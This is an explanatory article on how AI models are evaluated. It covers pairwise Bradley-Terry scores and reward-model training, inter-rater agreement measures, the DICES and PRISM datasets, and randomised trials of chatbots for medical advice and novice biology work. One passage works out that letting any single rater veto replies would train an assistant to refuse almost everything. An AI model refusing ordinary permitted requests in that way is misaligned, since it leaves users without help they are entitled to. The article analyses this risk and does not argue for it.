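Most pairwise scores rest on a model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each reply (or each assistant) a single number for its strength. If A has strength *a* and B has strength *b*, the probability that a rater prefers A is:

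P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*a* − *b*)))

Equal strengths give 50%. To go from votes to scores, turn the formula round:

*a* − *b* = ln(P / (1 − P))

Suppose A wins 64 of 100 comparisons against B. The odds are 64/36, or 1.78, and the natural logarithm of 1.78 is 0.58, so A's score is 0.58 higher than B's. Public leaderboards often present the same gap in Elo points, a scale from chess on which 400 points mean odds of ten to one. On that scale, the gap is 400 × log10(1.78), or 100 points. A 100-point lead, which can look large in a league table, means that raters still prefer the other assistant more than a third of the time.

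Only the differences between these scores are meaningful. Adding 1,000 to every score doesn't change any prediction, so a high score doesn't show that an assistant is good in absolute terms, let alone safe.

The model also lets a tester compare assistants that raters never judged against each other. If A beats B 64% of the time and B beats C 64% of the time, the gaps in strength add up to 1.15, and A should beat C about 76% of the time. This works only if each assistant has the same strength for every rater and topic, which is a strong assumption. In the study by Kirk and colleagues, zephyr-7b did well in conversations about controversial subjects but not when people could talk about anything, and claude-2 showed the opposite pattern.

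Developers use the same formula to train the reward model for RLHF, which gives each reply a number, *r*. For each comparison in the training data, one reply won and the other lost, and the developer calculates a penalty, or loss:

loss = −ln( 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*_winner − *r*_loser))) )

The expression inside the outer brackets is the Bradley-Terry probability that the reward model gave to what the rater actually chose. Training then goes as follows:

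1. At the start, the reward model may give both replies the same number. It has put 50% on the rater's choice, and the loss is −ln 0.5, or 0.69.
2. The training software changes the reward model slightly so that the winner's number rises relative to the loser's. With a gap of 0.58 in the right direction, the loss falls to −ln 0.64, or 0.45. With the same gap in the wrong direction, it would be 1.02.
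3. The size of each push equals the probability that the reward model had put on the wrong reply. A confident mistake leads to a big correction, while a prediction that was already 95% right leads to hardly any.
4. If 64 raters out of 100 preferred A and 36 preferred B, their pushes balance exactly when the gap is 0.58. At that point the prediction matches the vote.

The score is calculated from the votes alone, so a 64% win rate for A gives a score of 0.58 whatever the raters' reasons were. Everyone may have found the two replies close and leaned slightly towards A. Or 64% of raters may firmly prefer A and 36% firmly prefer B, perhaps because A takes a political side. Or 28% of raters may have read carefully and all chosen A, while the other 72% chose at random, which also gives A 64% of the votes (28% plus half of 72%).

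Raters who click at random mostly make the gaps between scores smaller. If 80% of attentive raters prefer reply A, the true gap is 1.39. If a fifth of all raters choose at random, A's share drops to 74% and the gap to 1.05, but A still wins. A bias that many raters share does more harm, because it can change the winner and collecting more votes does not average it out.

Kirk and colleagues looked for such influences in their ratings. Longer replies scored higher, as did those with numbered points or a question at the end. Refusals scored lower, and phrases such as "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions" lowered scores by a smaller amount. Together, these features explained only 6% of the variation in scores, so format alone doesn't explain the scores. The penalty for refusals still matters for safety, because refusing is sometimes right.

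Asking raters for their reasons helps only partly. Kirk and colleagues asked participants before the conversations how important various qualities were to them in general, and afterwards how important the same qualities were to the choice they had just made. The two sets of answers correlated weakly.

Experts' choices can be just as hard to interpret. In *Performance of a domain-specific large language model in answering patient questions*, ten psychiatrists compared replies about an antidepressant from ChatGPT and from MIND, the specialised assistant. They marked MIND's replies as complete 70% of the time and ChatGPT's 56% of the time, and saw no real difference in safety. But they preferred ChatGPT's replies in 57.6% of comparisons, a lead of about 53 Elo points. This may be because ChatGPT's replies were about half as long, or because they were rated slightly more accurate. A reward model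 trained on these choices would learn to favour the less complete reply. Written critiques, like those from Project Lily's contractors, are one way to record the reasons behind a choice.

### How much of the agreement is chance?

Before relying on a score, a tester should check whether different raters give the same judgement. The obvious measure is the percentage of replies on which they agree, but this can look impressive when almost everything is safe. In the following example, two raters judge 100 replies:

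| | Rater 2: safe | Rater 2: unsafe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1: safe | 85 | 5 | 90 |
| Rater 1: unsafe | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

They agree on 90 replies. But two people who each called 90% of replies safe without reading them would also agree most of the time. Both would say "safe" for 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, and both would say "unsafe" for 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, which makes 82% in total. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, measures how much of the remaining room the raters have filled:

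kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. Perfect agreement would give 1 and chance agreement 0. The modest figure is fair because at least one rater called 15 of the replies unsafe, but both raters called only five of those unsafe. A third rater who called everything safe would agree with either of them 90% of the time but get a kappa of zero.

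The same percentage agreement can give a much higher kappa if unsafe replies are common. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), three pairs of raters each judged whether 30 replies broke particular rules. They agreed 88.9% of the time, with a kappa of 0.76. These figures imply that they would have agreed only about 54% of the time by chance, which is lower because the two answers were more evenly balanced. Chance agreement is lower still with six categories instead of two, and the 68.6% match in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* corresponds to a kappa of 0.56. Percentages from different tests are therefore not comparable, and kappas are only roughly comparable.

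Some researchers leave kappa out when one answer dominates. *Intent Laundering* (2026) does this and reports that pairs of human experts agreed 82% of the time on whether a reply was safe. Kappa is hard to interpret in such data, but leaving it out hides how well raters agree on the rare unsafe replies, which safety tests are meant to find. The simplest remedy is to publish the whole two-by-two table of the raters' answers.

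### Experts who disagree, and students who don't

When raters give marks on a scale, researchers often measure agreement with the intraclass correlation, or ICC. It estimates how much of the variation in marks comes from real differences between the replies rather than from differences between raters or from error. An ICC of 1 means that raters give the same marks, and many researchers treat anything below 0.40 as poor.

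By this standard, mental-health experts agree poorly. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three experts rated assistants' replies to mental-health prompts, and the ICC for a single expert was 0.27. Agreement was lowest, at 0.09, on whether replies kept proper boundaries and carried ethical disclaimers. The experts also disagreed most about the items with the highest stakes. The ten psychiatrists who rated MIND also agreed little, with a Kendall's W of 0.11 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement).

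Averaging more experts helps if their errors are random. A standard formula gives the reliability of an average of *k* raters, where *r* is the reliability of one:

reliability of the average = *k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

Averaging the scores of three experts, each with a reliability of 0.27, gives a reliability of 0.53, and averaging nine at 0.23 gives 0.73. *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025) shows a similar rise for simulated counselling sessions in Japanese. On most scales, a single expert's reliability was 0.20 to 0.26, and that of the averaged scores was 0.79 to 0.84. Each transcript had eight to ten raters, but not always the same ones, so the paper treats the higher figures as descriptive only.

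However, *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* found that experts disagreed systematically rather than at random. When one gave a high mark, others gave low ones, because they worked from different clinical frameworks. Averaging their marks produces a stable score that may not reflect any expert's professional opinion.

Training raters in a shared scheme can produce much better agreement. In *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using LLM-Based Assessments* (2026), psychology students learned a common scheme for coding therapy transcripts, and every ICC between human raters was at least 0.60. The task was different, so the comparison with the experts is loose, but it suggests that agreement depends heavily on whether raters have learned to apply the same definitions. Agreement is weak evidence that the ratings are right, since students who have all learned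 a poor definition will still agree with each other.

### DICES and PRISM

Most annotation projects have three to five raters per conversation, which is too few to tell a stray vote from a minority opinion. Aroyo and colleagues used far more raters for the DICES dataset. They selected 350 conversations, each up to five turns long, in which testers had provoked an early chatbot into saying something undesirable. After they removed unreliable raters, 104 people in the US had judged every conversation. The researchers had recruited raters to balance age and ethnic groups. A second set of 990 conversations had 60 to 70 ratings each from people in the US and India.

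In the smaller set, just over 60% of all ratings were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure". *SimBench* (2025) reprints an item from the larger set that may show why people differed. After someone says they are fine, the chatbot replies that they don't have to talk to it if they don't want to. A rater could read this as politeness or as brushing off a person in distress.

The researchers also compared ethnic groups, and which group agreed most depended on the measure. Latine raters agreed most on a measure of inter-rater reliability, but White raters agreed most when measured by the share who chose the most popular answer. Each group had only 13 to 25 people, so both results are weak evidence about the wider populations. Aroyo and colleagues concluded that background matters for some safety judgements, but that some characteristics matter more than others.

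The widest gap was between the crowd and the experts. An in-house trust and safety specialist had labelled each of the 350 conversations, and five others had checked the label. The crowd's majority vote differed from the expert label in 34% of the conversations. In 30%, the expert label was "unsafe" and the crowd's was "safe", and in only 4% was it the reverse. If the experts labelled half of the conversations "unsafe", as the sampling plan suggests, the crowd's majority vote was "safe" for about 60% of those.

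PRISM, the dataset Kirk and colleagues collected in late 2023, is more about preferences than safety. Its participants were born in 75 countries and held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. Each person wrote an opening message, rated replies from up to four models and then continued with their favourite. The researchers encouraged participants to discuss their values and controversial subjects, because these were areas where the researchers expected people to disagree.

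The ranking of models depended on who rated them. Compared with the overall ranking, palm-2 was four places lower among participants in the US, llama-7b was seven lower in Asia and mistral-7b was seven higher in Africa. Some of this variation is noise, because even random groups of 100 people produced quite different rankings. But people also differed when they asked nearly the same question, such as whether God exists. In the US sample, the most popular model had only a 45% chance of being someone's favourite when shown with three others.

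Kirk and colleagues then simulated letting a small group choose one model for everybody. When 100 white Americans chose, the average result for the whole population was at least as good as when a representative group of 100 chose, but non-white participants were worse off. All participants were English-speaking online workers, so PRISM probably understates how much people differ worldwide.

The models in both studies are long out of date, but people still disagree. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025), men's and women's ratings of the toxicity of identical replies differed by 18%. Black participants rated replies 44% higher for emotional awareness than white participants did, and conservatives rated them 27.9% higher than liberals did.

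### Error to remove, or a difference to keep?

Many developers treat disagreement as error. They assume each reply has a correct label that raters sometimes miss, so they rely on better training, clearer rules and a majority vote. Voting greatly reduces errors when raters make mistakes independently. If five raters each independently mislabel a safe reply 20% of the time, their majority is wrong only 6% of the time. But voting doesn't correct mistakes that most raters share. If most lay raters have never heard of a drug interaction, adding a thousand more will only make the wrong answer look more certain.

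Others regard disagreement as information about how different people experience a reply. A joke that most raters find harmless may be degrading to the minority it is about, and a majority vote leaves their objection out of the score. Preserving disagreement may also have practical benefits. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* trained models on the same kind of feedback combined in different ways, and found that preserving disagreement reduced toxicity 53% more than a majority vote did. This is one study with one main outcome, and less toxic replies are not necessarily more useful or accurate.

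A good deal of disagreement may fit neither description. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that language models disagreed with people, and with each other, mostly on the texts that also divided people. The paper attributes much of this to ambiguity in the text or in the coding instructions. That explanation is plausible, though models learn from human writing and so could also share human blind spots. Researchers could rewrite the instructions and see whether the disagreement shrinks. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) found that any two AI annotators gave conflicting labels to 10% to 20% of the items in a well-known safety dataset.

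Testers can partly separate these causes by showing raters some of the same replies a week later. A rater who contradicts their earlier judgement is making errors or guessing. If two raters each stay consistent but disagree with each other, they probably hold different standards or know different things, and a short written reason will often show which. Aroyo and colleagues admit that they can't fully distinguish sincere disagreement from careless rating or poor task design in DICES.

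The choice between the two views affects which replies a developer treats as unsafe. If 40% of the public would call a reply unsafe, it would almost certainly pass a majority vote of 104 raters, but it would fail 35% of the time with a panel of three drawn at random, depending on who was picked. The large panel fixes this problem if the 40% are mistaken, but if they have a real objection, it only makes the developer more certain to ignore them.

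A developer who takes minority objections seriously could instead flag any reply that a fifth of raters, or a fifth of any one group, call unsafe. This protects people whom a majority would outvote, but it needs large groups. In a group of 13, three votes are enough to flag a reply. If each rater wrongly objects to a safe reply 10% of the time, the group will flag it about 13% of the time. Letting any single rater veto a reply would be worse. With 104 raters who each wrongly object 2% of the time, 88% of safe replies would fail, and an assistant trained to avoid those failures would refuse almost everything.

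The sensible way to handle disagreement between raters depends on the type of harm. A developer should rely on qualified experts to judge whether a dose is dangerous, since that is a matter of fact, and treat crowd raters' disagreement as a sign that users need a clearer warning. If the question is whether a joke is degrading, the answer depends on the people it concerns, so their ratings should be counted separately. Mental-health replies are harder because the experts themselves disagree on principle. In those cases, it may be safer to withhold a reply that any expert still considers harmful after discussion than to average the experts' ratings.

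Even when raters agree completely, someone also has to decide which ratings count as unsafe. *Intent Laundering* had its experts use a five-step scale, then reduced it to two categories and counted "moderately unsafe" as safe. Counting it as unsafe would have raised the share of unsafe replies, even with the same ratings.

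## Does an assistant that scores well alone also help novices?

Raters and experts judge an assistant's reply to a request that somebody else wrote. A novice has to write the request, understand the reply and decide what to do, and any of these steps can go wrong even if the model can answer correctly. Researchers can test directly whether an assistant helps novices by giving one to some of them, leaving others without one, and comparing what they decide.

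### A trial with 1,298 members of the public

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, which *Nature Medicine* published in February 2026, Bean, Payne and colleagues did this for medical advice. They ran the trial between August and October 2024, as follows:

1. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common conditions, from a cold to bleeding around the brain. They revised each one until they all agreed on the best course of action.
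2. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions that each scenario could point to. Their combined lists became the answer key.
3. The researchers recruited 1,298 UK adults online and randomly gave them one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or no model. People in the last group, the control group, could use whatever they would normally use at home.
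4. Participants worked through up to two scenarios each. They chose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. The researchers stopped at 600 responses per group.

In one scenario, the participant is a 20-year-old student who suddenly gets a terrible headache at the cinema. The text also gives his degree subject and his family's medical history. The doctors included such extra details in every scenario so that participants, like real patients, had to work out what mattered.

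The researchers also gave the scenarios and both questions directly to the models. Working alone, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. Participants who used the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as theirs. At those odds, if a third of the participants with a model succeeded, about 47% of the control group did.

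Choosing the right level of care was harder for everyone. The models alone got it right 56.3% of the time, and people using them got it right less than 44.2% of the time. No group with a model differed significantly from the control group. Across all groups, 43% of choices were right, compared with 20% for random guessing. All the groups tended to underestimate how urgent the situation was. Even with 600 responses per group, the study could easily have missed a true difference of five percentage points, so the models may have helped or hurt slightly.

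People who had used GPT-4o were still more likely than the control group to say they would recommend language models to friends and family for medical purposes. A developer that had asked only this question would have counted the result as a success.

In the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice*, a GP on the research team warns that asking a language model about symptoms can be dangerous. The trial partly supports this, because many participants who used a model chose too little care. But many without a model did too, and the trial doesn't show that the models led people to choose worse care than they would have without them.

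### Where the right answer got lost

Bean and colleagues also searched the conversations for relevant conditions, which makes it possible to follow the right answer from the model to the participant:

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
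| Participant names one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

On average, relevant conditions were named about 26 percentage points less often when a participant described the case instead of a doctor's text. The rate fell by at least another 34 points between the conversation and the participant's answer, so the larger loss came after the model had already mentioned a relevant condition. Command R+ was the weakest model alone but mentioned a relevant condition most often in conversation, although the margins of error for the conversations overlap.

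To explain the first loss, the researchers read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out important information. Seven of those participants added symptoms later, either unprompted or because the model asked. One participant in the gallstones scenario complained of severe stomach pain but didn't say where it was or how often it came, and the model suggested indigestion.

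The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), a syndicated *New York Times* report, describes about half of the mistakes as apparent user error. This overstates the evidence a bit. About half of a small sample of opening messages were incomplete, and the true share could be from about 36% to 70%. Calling this an error also seems harsh. Doctors ask questions because patients don't know which symptoms matter, and Bean told the *New York Times* that assistants should ask them too.

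Small differences in wording also mattered a lot. Two participants told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and pain from light. It advised one to rest in a dark room and consider painkillers, and sent the other to the emergency room. Only the second had said that the headache came on suddenly, a medically important detail that gave the model some reason to treat the messages differently. But a stiff neck with sensitivity to light is alarming in itself, and the model could have asked the first participant how the headache began.

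The second loss happened when participants chose among the model's suggestions. The models' replies included an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were right. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were right. Someone who picked from the model's suggestions at random would have done almost as well. Lay raters of medical replies have the same difficulty. Two participants seem to have judged the model as they would a person, and one said it had "seemed pretty confident".

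Part of the second loss may come from the scoring. A response counted as right if any condition on the list matched the answer key, with no penalty for wrong ones, so longer lists had an advantage. A participant who copied every condition the model mentioned would have succeeded about two-thirds of the time. But the scoring doesn't explain why the control group did better, unless its members wrote longer lists.

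### Exam questions and simulated patients

Developers usually test a medical assistant on exam questions before releasing it, and may also have another language model play the patient. Bean and colleagues tried both methods to see whether either would have predicted their results.

The researchers built the exam from 236 questions in MedQA, a collection based on medical licensing exams, choosing questions that matched the conditions in the ten scenarios. The models mostly scored above 60%, roughly the pass mark for human candidates. But their scores were largely unrelated to how well participants did with the same model and scenario. In several cases, a model answered more than 80% of the questions on a condition correctly, while fewer than 20% of participants using it succeeded.

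Some of this mismatch is probably noise, because only six questions covered tinnitus and ten covered bleeding around the brain. The overall gap is harder to attribute to noise, since exam scores were higher than participants' success rates for naming conditions in all 30 combinations of model and scenario, and for choosing care in 26 of them.

To simulate patients, the researchers gave GPT-4o each scenario, told it that it had no medical knowledge, and had it consult each of the three models ten times. These simulated users chose the right care in 57.3% of conversations and named a relevant condition in 60.7%, well above the human figures. They were also far too consistent. In 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and model, they chose the right care either every time or never, while people given the same scenario made a range of choices.

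A developer who relied on these simulated users would have wrongly expected most patients to do well, and would have had little idea which scenarios would cause trouble. For choice of care, simulated users' scores only weakly predicted people's scores. Among GPT-4o users, people scored about three points higher on scenarios where simulated users scored ten points higher, and the relationship was no stronger for the other two models. For naming conditions, there was no relationship. This was one simple simulation with a 2024 model, and a later section considers whether better ones can do more.

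### How far does the result carry?

The participants had no symptoms and were doing a short online task for £2.25. Someone in real pain might try much harder, or might be too frightened to type a careful message. In the *New York Times* report that The Star republished, Stanford researcher Ethan Goh similarly says that people may talk about made-up problems differently from their own.

It isn't clear which way using written cases biases the result. Participants had a description of every symptom that mattered, which no patient has. But a patient with a bad stomach ache knows exactly where it hurts and can answer questions about it that a written case doesn't cover.

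The control group was also quite a strong comparison. Most of its members used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, most often the National Health Service's, which is free and written for the public. An assistant might compare better in a country without such a website. The medical conditions were also common, so people could recognise some of them without help. An assistant might be more useful for a rare disease.

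The trial also used older models. In the report that The Star republished, OpenAI says that it has since retired the version in the trial, that its newer models answer health questions much better, and that current ChatGPT models are about six times as likely to ask a follow-up question. This is company data, and follow-up questions could still be uncommon after a sixfold rise if they were rare to begin with. The claim also concerns what the assistant does, which the trial showed can reveal little about what users decide. Bean and colleagues accept that newer models will probably score higher on medical tests, but say it is unclear whether users will benefit or the gap will simply widen.

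### What tests with newer models have found

The best evidence on follow-up questions comes from Google. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) describe an assistant that they offered to Fitbit app users between June 2025 and April 2026. Altogether, 13,917 people completed a conversation about their own symptoms. The researchers randomly gave each person one of five versions, all built on Gemini 2.0 Flash. One let the user lead, much as an ordinary chatbot does, and the other four interviewed the user with varying amounts of freedom. All five produced a list of possible diagnoses.

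The interviewing versions were more accurate, by 27.57% on average. The two that asked the questions doctors learn in training had the right diagnosis among their top five in 77.5% of cases, compared with 72.1% for the two that made up their own questions, a difference that could be due to chance. Asking questions seems to matter more than following a standard list.

This is good evidence about the first of the two losses in the Oxford trial. People talked about real symptoms, and the assistant did better when they didn't have to guess what was relevant. But Breda and colleagues scored the assistant's list, not the user's decision, so the comparable Oxford figure is the share of conversations in which the model mentioned a relevant condition (66% to 73%), not the share of participants who then named one. The study also had no group without AI, and it relied on 1,228 participants' own reports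 of a healthcare provider's diagnosis, which some may have misremembered or misreported.

People also seem to like assistants that ask them questions. In *Towards Better Health Conversations*, Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025) had 130 people discuss a health question of their own with both ordinary Gemini 2.5 Flash and a version trained to ask for context. Participants used the two in random order and weren't told which was which. They rated the second version as more helpful, more relevant and better tailored to them. In earlier interviews, people valued the questions even when they delayed the answer by several turns. These findings remove one reason a company might have for not building assistants that ask questions. However, Sayres and colleagues measured what people thought of the conversation, not whether they learned anything true.

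Evidence on whether newer models give safer advice is less encouraging, though it doesn't come from controlled trials with users. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) analysed 15,555 health conversations donated by ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. An AI grader marked about one in five as high-risk. That share rose from GPT-3.5 through GPT-5.1 in all four countries, then fell with GPT-5.2 in India and Nigeria.

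This doesn't necessarily mean the newer models were worse. People may bring harder questions to an assistant they have learned to trust. Each conversation also got the score of its riskiest reply, so if conversations have grown longer, more of them would count as high-risk even if the average reply were just as safe. Random assignment would deal with the first problem in an experiment, but these users chose their own questions.

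OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer health tool, in January 2026. Researchers gave it 60 cases written by clinicians, each in 16 variations, and it recommended too little urgency in 52% of the emergencies, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center's summary, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. OpenAI replied that people are meant to give the tool more context through follow-up questions, and that a single response to a scenario doesn't reflect typical use (Advisory Board, 2026).

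The objection is reasonable, but it also applies to favourable scores from single responses. In the Oxford trial, adding a real user made the results worse. John Mafi, a UCLA doctor quoted by Advisory Board, drew the more useful conclusion that companies should run controlled trials before releasing tools like this.

None of these studies settles whether current assistants help novices make better medical decisions. A trial could test this by randomly assigning people to use a current assistant, a version that interviews them first, or only their usual sources, and then scoring what they decide to do. Nobody appears to have published such a trial yet.

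### The preformulation gap

Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues argue in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) that most tests of medical LLMs start too late. The tester gives the model a case in which somebody has already picked out the relevant facts, while a real patient may start with "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisning". The "preformulation gap" is their term for the distance between a vague or misleading complaint and a problem a clinician could work with. They think an assistant should help the patient cross this gap before it gives advice.

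When the researchers typed that message into ChatGPT in July 2026, it gave advice about fluids and bland food, then listed warning signs, and then asked some questions, including whether the person had any major medical conditions. In their example, the patient has diabetes and has skipped an insulin injection, so the vomiting could be a sign of a life-threatening emergency. Someone who feels ill and stops reading after the food advice would miss the question about medical conditions.

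The researchers wrote four such cases and ran them on models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with and without a short instruction. The instruction was to start with the few questions most likely to change how urgent the problem seemed, correct any risky plan the patient mentioned, recommend a suitable level of care, and provide a summary the patient could read to a clinician. It contained no facts about the cases.

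The models gave self-care advice before the patient had answered any questions in 9 of 12 runs without the instruction, and in none with it. They usually asked questions in both conditions, but without the instruction they often did so in the same message as the advice. The exception was a patient who wrote "chest hurt", which all three models treated as a possible emergency from the start. The instruction therefore seems to make the most difference when the patient makes the problem sound harmless.

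However, an assistant that asked questions first didn't necessarily ask the right ones. In a second set of runs, another language model played the patient and revealed facts only if asked. In one of three runs of the vomiting case without the instruction, the diabetes came up before the patient mentioned skipping insulin. This happened in none of the three runs with the instruction. A developer who only counted questions would have seen an improvement.

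Hua and colleagues present their small study as a demonstration. It had four cases with one run per model and condition, it involved no human users, and the researchers scored the transcripts themselves. The simulated patient is a particular weakness because simulated patients predicted real ones poorly in the Oxford trial.

The idea also mainly addresses the first loss in that trial. Better questions would give the model more complete information, but participants also failed to pick out the right condition when the model had already mentioned it. The summary for a clinician might help with that, since it leaves the choice to someone qualified to make it. Otherwise, the assistant would need to make its most important recommendation much easier to notice, for instance by giving one clear next step before a list of possible causes. Another user test would be needed to find out whether that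 works.

The assistant may already have access to some of the missing facts. When Roy Chowdhury and Garimella showed their AI grader what users had revealed in earlier conversations, it rated about a quarter of the conversations that had looked safe as unsafe for that person. For example, it rated fitness advice as fairly safe until it had information about the user's medical conditions. An assistant with access to this history could check it before giving advice, although some people would rather it didn't remember their illnesses.

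### When a novice's success is the danger

Testers want to know whether an assistant lets novices do dangerous things they couldn't otherwise do. Here, unlike with patients, they hope it doesn't help. The best models beat experts on some written biology tests, and governments and AI companies worry that these models could help untrained people misuse biology. But a model's score on a written test doesn't show whether it can help a novice do the laboratory work.

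*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of this question. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks working on a set of tasks without human guidance. Of these, 77 could use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other 76 could use only the internet. The models ran without their usual safety classifiers, so the trial tested how much the models could help, not whether the companies' safeguards would have blocked that help.

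Four people with a model (5.2%) and five without one (6.6%) completed the main sequence of tasks, a difference that chance could easily explain (*P* = 0.759). With only nine successes, the trial was unlikely to detect any but a very large effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%, it would have needed more than 300 people in each group.

The researchers therefore later pooled the results across the tasks. They estimated that a model makes success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This range means the models may have reduced success by a quarter, made no difference or more than doubled it. People with a model also tended to get further through the tasks, even when they didn't finish. Hong and colleagues conclude that the models of mid-2025 didn't substantially increase completion but may have helped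 modestly.

Over the eight weeks, participants with a model came to think it helped them less, while those without one became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

As in the Oxford trial, strong test scores didn't give novices a clear advantage, but the similar results call for different decisions. A health service should want evidence that an assistant helps before recommending it to patients, so finding no benefit is reason enough to wait. Someone deciding whether a model is safe to release needs evidence that it doesn't help with dangerous work, which an interval reaching 2.62 can't provide. At most, the interval makes a very large effect unlikely for the models and training these participants had. Novices with a later model or more practice could do better.

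## Do users and experts judge the same help alike?

The Oxford trial showed that people may recommend an assistant even when it hasn't clearly improved their decisions. Users know whether they felt helped, and subject experts can tell whether a reply was correct, but neither group necessarily knows the outcome, such as whether a patient remembered to ask the doctor about a side effect. A few studies have collected more than one of these judgements about the same help, so we can see how closely they agree.

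### Google's visit-preparation trial

Tan, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, tested whether an assistant could help people get ready for a doctor's appointment. The trial ran in the Google Health app from November 2025 to May 2026, with US adults who said they wanted to prepare for a visit. It worked like this:

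1. The researchers randomly gave each person one of three versions of an assistant. All three ran on the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and looked the same. Only their hidden instructions differed.
2. The control version had short instructions to answer health questions, avoid diagnosis and treatment advice, and keep a summary for the visit. The two structured versions also had to ask about the person's situation, explain what would probably happen at the visit, give background information and suggest questions for the doctor. One gave shorter replies than the other, but their results were similar, so the researchers combined them.
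3. Straight after the conversation, users rated how prepared, confident and satisfied they felt on five-point scales.
4. Three primary care clinicians reviewed a random sample of completed conversations without knowing the study's design. One clinician read each conversation and rated every step for safety, appropriateness, completeness and, where relevant, fit with the patient.

The analysis covers 866 conversations with 802 people. Clinicians reviewed 272 of them, and users filled in surveys about 460. The researchers counted a rating of 4 or 5 as positive. The clinicians' figures below count only conversations in which every relevant step got a positive rating.

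| Share of conversations with a positive rating | Control | Structured |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians: complete | 50.6% | 67.2% |
| Clinicians: fitted the patient | 90.4% | 98.9% |
| Clinicians: safe | 96.4% | 93.7% |
| Clinicians: appropriate | 91.6% | 93.7% |
| Users: felt prepared | 57.0% | 73.8% |
| Users: knew what to ask | 67.1% | 81.4% |
| Users: satisfied | 62.0% | 74.0% |

The differences in safety and appropriateness could easily be due to chance, but the structured version did significantly better on every other measure in the table. Since the model was the same throughout, this is good evidence that better instructions alone can make an assistant more useful to patients and, in a clinician's judgment, more complete.

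Google tested its own model in its own app, and its parent company, Alphabet, funded the study. Random assignment and blinded review limit how much this could bias the results, but Google also chose the comparison and wrote the criteria. Clinicians rated the same steps that the structured version was told to carry out, which gave it an advantage over a control with almost no instructions on how to prepare someone.

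The two groups were also less alike than random assignment would suggest. The researchers assigned 5,960 people to a version, but most never started a conversation, and the researchers excluded conversations that were empty or off-topic. Of the remaining conversations, 22% in the control group concerned a new or sudden problem, compared with 12% in the structured group. After the researchers adjusted for the type of visit and other differences, users of the structured version were still more likely to feel prepared, know what to ask and be satisfied.

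Users and clinicians may have been responding to different things even where the same version scored higher with both. Clinicians found the suggested questions about equally complete in both versions (88.5% for the control and 89.0% for the structured version), yet users of the structured version were 14 percentage points more likely to feel confident about what to ask. They may have noticed that the questions fitted their situation better, as clinicians also found, or the guided conversation may have felt more thorough.

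The trial has very little evidence on what happened at the appointments. Two weeks later, only 59 respondents had seen a clinician. Among them, 33 of the 46 who had used the structured version (72%) said they had raised their prepared topics, as did 9 of the 13 in the control group (69%). These proportions are almost the same, but with so few people the true difference could be large in either direction.

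### What the missing correlation can show

Tan and colleagues also compared users' and clinicians' ratings of the same conversations, and found no significant correlation between any survey question and any clinical rating. A correlation runs from −1 to 1. It would be 1 if users and clinicians ranked the conversations in the same order, and about 0 if one ranking didn't help predict the other. They conclude that satisfaction is independent of clinical quality and not a proxy for it.

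Users and clinicians both preferred the structured version on average, but a better version can raise both averages without the two groups agreeing about individual conversations. The structured version raised the share of complete conversations and the share of prepared users by about 17 points each. By themselves, these two gains would produce a correlation of only about 0.03.

The test was also demanding, because the researchers checked whether each correlation was stronger than 0.3, which they regarded as moderate, rather than whether it differed from zero. Even if all 272 reviewed conversations had come with a survey, an observed correlation would have needed to reach about 0.40 to pass, before any correction for testing many pairs, so a real but modest relationship would usually have failed. Nearly all the observed correlations were between −0.3 and 0.3, which makes a strong relationship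 unlikely but does not rule out a weaker one.

Safety is especially hard to test this way because clinicians rated nearly everything as safe. For the safety of the summaries, every conversation got a 5, so no correlation could exist. Where a few conversations did score badly, a correlation can still look weak even if users are rather good at noticing them. Suppose that 6 of 100 conversations are unsafe and 26 users are dissatisfied:

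| | Satisfied | Dissatisfied | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 72 | 22 | 94 |
| Unsafe | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Total | 74 | 26 | 100 |

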